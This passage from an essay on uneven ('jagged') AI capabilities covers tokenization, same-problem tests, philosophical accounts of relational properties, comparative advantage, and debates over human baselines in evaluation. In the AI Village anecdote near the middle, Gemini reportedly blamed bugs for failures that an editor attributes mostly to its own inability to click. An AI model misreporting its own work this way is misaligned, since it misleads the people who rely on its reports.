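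This objection weakens the word-problem results more than the cipher results. *LPDS* (2026), a later test built on GSM-Symbolic, adds more names and objects but keeps the same number ranges, so it doesn't remove the difference that Długosz and colleagues found. The phrase "Logic-Preserving Difficulty Scaling" in its full title implies that two problems can share their logic and still differ in difficulty.

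### Different inputs for the same question

Software cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it, so a word such as *strawberry* may arrive as two or three fragments rather than as individual letters. Counting its letters is therefore a different problem for the model than for a human reader. Two questions with identical structures can likewise reach a model as very different inputs.

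McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% when they were in lower-case words, and 17% when the words were in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". The way the model's input is split into fragments probably matters here, since unusual capitals tend to break words into more of them.

We could say that GPT-4 is uneven here if we count the software that splits text into tokens as part of the system. Otherwise, we could say that it received one clear question and one garbled one. Similarly, someone who can't tell red from green may read a blue and yellow map easily but fail with a red and green copy. That failure is evidence about their eyesight but not their sense of direction. A company that uses a language model gets the model and this software together, so for most practical purposes they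 are one system.

Tokenization doesn't fully explain the unequal performance. GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so it had information about their letters. The researchers made their unlikely sentences by replacing words with others that had the same number of letters and tokens, and then shuffled those words to make jumbled sentences. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time if it was a jumbled one. Differences in tokenization can hardly explain a gap that large.

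### Gaps between fields

The same-problem test can't compare mathematics with vision. Suppose a system solves every version of every algebra problem and fails every version of every clock-reading problem. Its spread within each family of problems is 0, yet most people would call it extremely jagged. To say it is worse at clocks than at algebra in any sense beyond the raw scores, we still need a way to compare the two tests.

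In the GSM-Symbolic results, 54% of the variation in Gemma2-9B's performance was between versions of the same problem. Interpreting that variation doesn't require a scale of difficulty, apart from an allowance for larger numbers. The other 46% was between different problems, some of which may have been harder than others, so a scale is needed to interpret it.

Whether the car question can test for unequal performance on the same problem depends on the question it is compared with. The question about going to a café is worded similarly but has a different solution, so a model that gets the café right and the repair shop wrong has not failed the same-problem test. A better comparison would be a question about a man who has to take his bicycle to be repaired and asks whether to ride it there or go by bus without it. If a model's answers account for the need to bring the bicycle but not the car,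 its performance is uneven on two versions of one problem, whether or not people find either version easy.

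## Whether a relative property can be a real one

According to the relative argument, unevenness is not a property of the system itself, because comparing algebra with clock-reading needs an outside scale. This could mean that facts about the system alone don't determine how uneven it is, which seems right for gaps between fields. It could also mean that unevenness is only a human way of looking at the system and not a fact about it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because many ordinary facts involve more than one thing.

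### Velocity, poison and looking red

A property is *intrinsic* if a thing would have it whatever else existed, such as a brick's shape. A *relational* property also involves something else, such as the brick's being heavier than a certain book. An *observer-dependent* property depends on how somebody perceives or judges the thing.

Velocity is relational. A passenger seated on a train can have a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and 100 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Being poisonous to humans is relational too. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a dog, so "poisonous" is incomplete unless we specify the animal. But death cap mushrooms killed people before anyone knew to avoid them, and they would still kill people if everybody believed they were safe.

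Looking red is different. A ripe tomato looks red to most people but not to someone with severe red-green colour blindness. If everyone's eyes changed tomorrow, tomatoes might stop looking red without any change in the tomatoes. (If everyone's livers changed, death caps might stop being poisonous too. But nobody has to look at a mushroom, or think anything about it, for it to be poisonous.)

When "jagged" means that a model's pattern of strengths differs from the human one, it is a relative term like "poisonous to humans". The index J measures the model against humans, but the difference exists whether or not anyone notices it. Morris and colleagues can therefore be right that jaggedness is inherently anthropocentric, even if it doesn't depend on how things look to people.

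Unequal success on equally hard tasks is more like velocity, because whether a system shows it depends on the scale of difficulty. Any object is at rest in some frame of reference, and any single profile is flat if we may stretch the scale of each task separately. But two trains moving relative to each other can't both be at rest in one frame, and two systems can't both be flat on the same scales if each beats the other at something. The comparison is imperfect because physics treats all frames in steady motion as equally good, while some scales of difficulty are better than others. The levels in Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe tests predict which questions a model will get right, so we have better reason to treat them as measures of difficulty than arbitrary numbers.

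The unpredictability of a model's failures seems closest to looking red, because it depends on the observer. If users learned which questions a model gets wrong, the model could become less jagged in this sense without changing any of its answers.

### What survives a change of baseline

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that objective facts are those that stay the same when the viewpoint changes, and that a fact is more objective the more such changes it survives. Passengers on different trains disagree about how fast a third train is going, but they agree about how fast it is catching up with a fourth. We can test claims about jaggedness in the same way by changing the baseline.

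| Claim | With another baseline |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro has a J of 1.50 | Changes |
| Mathematics is its better subject | Can reverse |
| It beat the average AIME contestant and lost to the average person on ARC-AGI-1 | Stays the same |
| If two systems each beat the other at something, at least one is uneven on any common scale | Stays the same |
| GPT-4 decoded a shift of 3 far more often than a shift of 2 | Stays the same |

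The claim about the average contestant passes Nozick's test because it specifies the people it is about. We could make the claim about J pass in the same way. "Gemini 2.5 Pro has a J of 1.50 relative to these contestants and these puzzle-solvers" is true whoever says it, just as the sleeping passenger's speed relative to the track is the same for everyone. So a claim may fail the test only because it leaves out what it is relative to.

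That also makes the test rather easy to pass. "The tomato looks red to Ann" is true from every viewpoint too. The test is most informative for claims that pass without naming a baseline, as the claims about the two systems and about GPT-4 do. Even then, the result depends on which changes we allow. No claim about performance would pass if we allowed a change that counted wrong answers as right.

In 1981, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt proposed a different standard, that we have good reason to think something is real if several independent methods detect it. Language models' weakness in long-term memory might meet this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues found it using a list of human abilities, and failures on work that lasts for weeks would be separate evidence. But Wimsatt warned that methods that look independent can share a mistake. If an evaluator compares a model with people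 and then with difficulty levels that people wrote, both results could reflect the same human idea of what is hard.

A critic might say that the claims that survive are too few to matter. One mind rarely dominates another of a different kind. Knowing that at least one of two minds is uneven helps little if nobody can say which. The same-problem test covers ciphers and school arithmetic, but people who call AI jagged are usually thinking of a model that does Olympiad mathematics and can't read a clock.

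The critic is right about gaps between fields, and nobody has a baseline-free measure of how jagged a model is overall. But unevenness between versions of the same problem made up roughly half of the variation in Gemma2-9B's answers to school problems. A fact can also matter a great deal even if it is relative to a baseline. A parent with a toddler and a garden full of berries wants to know which berries are poisonous to humans, whether or not birds can eat them safely.

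### Choosing the human baseline on purpose

Morris and colleagues deliberately chose a human baseline, as Chollet chose the human range of tasks. The case for this choice is strongest when dividing work between people and machines, because the division depends on how the machines compare with people.

Suppose an office has one person and one AI system, each available for an hour. The office needs ten invoices checked and as many letters as possible.

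| | Letters per hour | Invoices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 6 | 10 |
| AI's output divided by the person's | 10 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs. If it spends half an hour checking the invoices and the other half writing letters, it writes 30 letters while the person writes 6, for a total of 36. If the person checks the invoices instead, the AI writes 60. The person should therefore check the invoices, because the AI is only twice as productive at that but ten times as productive at writing letters. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, an idea that David Ricardo made famous in 1817.

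The calculation doesn't use the difficulty of either job. Counting lines instead of invoices would multiply both numbers in that column by the same amount and leave the ratio at 2. If the AI were ten times as productive as the person at both jobs, it wouldn't matter who did which, even if the AI looked uneven on some other scale. The AI's lead at letters is five times its lead at invoices, and the person is behind by the same proportions, so the jaggedness doesn't belong to either one alone.

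The example assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If the office could run as many copies of the AI as it liked for almost nothing, the AI would do both jobs and the ratios wouldn't matter.

Coey uses another model for jobs in which one bad part can spoil the whole. The output is the quality of every task multiplied together. This is called "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a firm can cheaply separate the tasks and give each to whoever does it better, the output is

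max(human₁, AI₁) × max(human₂, AI₂) × … × max(humanₙ, AIₙ)

Here is an imaginary job with four tasks, where quality is the chance of doing a task correctly. The person has a 0.9 chance on every task. The AI has a 0.99 chance on the first three and 0.3 on the last.

| Who does the work | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.29 |
| Person alone | 0.66 |
| AI does tasks 1 and 2, person does 3 and 4 | 0.79 |
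| AI does tasks 1 to 3, person does 4 | 0.87 |

A smoother AI with a 0.73 chance of success on every task would do about as well alone, with a 0.28 chance of completing all four. But it would add nothing to the person's work, because the person is better at every task. In this model, unevenness is an advantage when a firm can split up the job, but otherwise the AI's one weak task can make the whole job fail even if it does the other three well. Coey adds that many messy jobs come in bundles, and that the gains are limited if every bundle mixes things AI does well with things it does badly.

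Toner describes a job of this kind from an online experiment called AI Village, in which AI models had to sell merchandise. Google's Gemini sold some and wrote a blog post complaining of bugs, such as a publish button that didn't respond. According to an editor's note, Gemini couldn't click properly, although one of the bugs was real. A person who did the clicking might have rescued much of the work.

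Coey points out that today's jobs reflect economic conditions before AI, and expects firms to have a reason to divide those jobs more finely. The gaps that matter to an employer could therefore change even if the model and the people stayed the same.

### Gaps that the user can't see

A firm can only give each task to whoever does it better if somebody knows who that is. The economist Joshua Gans makes this the centre of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is

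0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If 6 metres is the most they can safely accept, they should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's average looks safe. But if they can see where the supports are, they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones, which makes the bridge much more useful even though it is as uneven as before.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, where the truth wanders at random. Its uncertainty about a task is the variance

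σ² = a × b / (a + b)

where *a* and *b* are the distances to the nearest known point on each side. In the middle of a gap of length 8, the variance is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. One unit from the edge, it is only 7/8.

A user gains 1 − σ²/q by relying on the AI for a task, where q is the amount of error they can tolerate, and gains nothing by doing without it. Users who can't see σ² for each task have to decide based on its average. If that average equals q, using the AI for everything gains them nothing overall. But by the model's formulas, users who could see σ² for each task, and used the AI only when σ² was below q, would get about a third of the value of a perfect AI.

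This separates the uncertainty at each task, which is the same for every user, from how visible that uncertainty is, which depends on what the user knows. Unpredictable failure combines the two. A pothole on an unlit road may be a better comparison than a red tomato, because the hole is there for every driver but surprises only those whose headlights don't show it.

Gans also argues that larger models can improve without becoming less jagged. With twice as many supports, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. This assumes that new knowledge is scattered in the same pattern as the old. A developer who deliberately filled the longest gaps would make the bridge more even, and Gans treats that as a separate kind of investment.

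Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people guess where the gaps are. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if there are equal numbers of questions in each, it will get a third of them wrong. A user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic will get no wrong answers. A model that is at least as good as another at everything can therefore do worse on the work people give it.

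To find out how people generalise, the researchers showed them a language model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed their estimate of the model's chances of getting another right. They collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task, and trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs. They compared the predicted beliefs with how eight models actually performed. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, but worst when the user needed to be 99% confident.

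The last place is weak evidence, because the eight scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models are also old, and each judgement followed a single answer, while regular users see thousands. But other experiments suggest that people don't easily learn where an AI's gaps are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a set of decision problems, and on average their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. That experiment didn't test predictions of ability, but users who expect a model to decide like a person may also expect it to fail like one.

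Morris and colleagues suggest measuring this directly, by comparing a model's profile on benchmarks with the profile its users experience. A mismatch could mean that users write poor prompts or that the benchmarks don't resemble real work.

### When human standards mislead

Critics of the human baseline mostly accept that a model can differ from people, but they doubt that evaluators draw the right conclusions from the difference. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, what it is able to compute under fair conditions. A model can have the competence for a task and still perform badly, much as a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves.

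Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they checked which one it treated as more probable. The model often did worse when asked. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which people barely notice because it is so easy for them. In an earlier comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

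Some of the valleys in a model's profile may therefore be caused by the test rather than by a lack of ability. But this reasoning could excuse almost any failure, since there is nearly always some extra demand to blame. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that can do the task and for whatever interferes with it. Researchers have found competing mechanisms in networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock, but nobody has shown anything as clear for the car question.

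They also object to dismissing a model's success because the model uses a different method from people. A network can add if it has learned a general way to add numbers, even one that no human uses, but not if it has only memorised a long list of sums.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the same distinction to image recognition and recommends what psychologists call species-fair tests. Such tests sometimes impose a machine's limitations on people. Image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. These answers looked absurd, but people who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

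A fair test may also need different materials for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected using human results. On patches selected using the networks' own results, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

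Firestone takes at least one difference between people and image-recognition networks to be real, because none of his corrections removed it. Nine networks were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, although the same networks could tell whether shapes were touching.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to the human side of the comparison. His term for the fault is *anthropofabulation*, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Many complaints about AI compare it with an imagined person who never makes silly mistakes, but real adults fail many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Using real test results corrects this, so the objection applies less to J than to comparisons with imagined people. But J can have a similar fault when its baseline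 mixes experts with ordinary adults, because the baseline then describes a person who may not exist.

Human standards can also overstate AI's abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that exams designed for people, such as medical licensing exams, rest on assumptions that fail for systems whose ability to memorise is very unlike a human's. Some of the peaks in a model's profile may therefore be as misleading as the valleys.

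The two sides concede a good deal to each other. Morris and colleagues admit that evaluators who work from a list of human mental abilities could overlook important skills that people don't have. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on language models can, and "presumably must", begin by comparing them with people, but they want human abilities to guide what researchers look for, not to be a condition that a machine has to meet.

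They still disagree about how to interpret particular failures. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) and found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a program. If counting was the problem, a psychologist who wants to know whether a model understands analogies should discount the failure, but it still matters to an employer who needs the puzzles solved, unless the model will be able to run programs at work.
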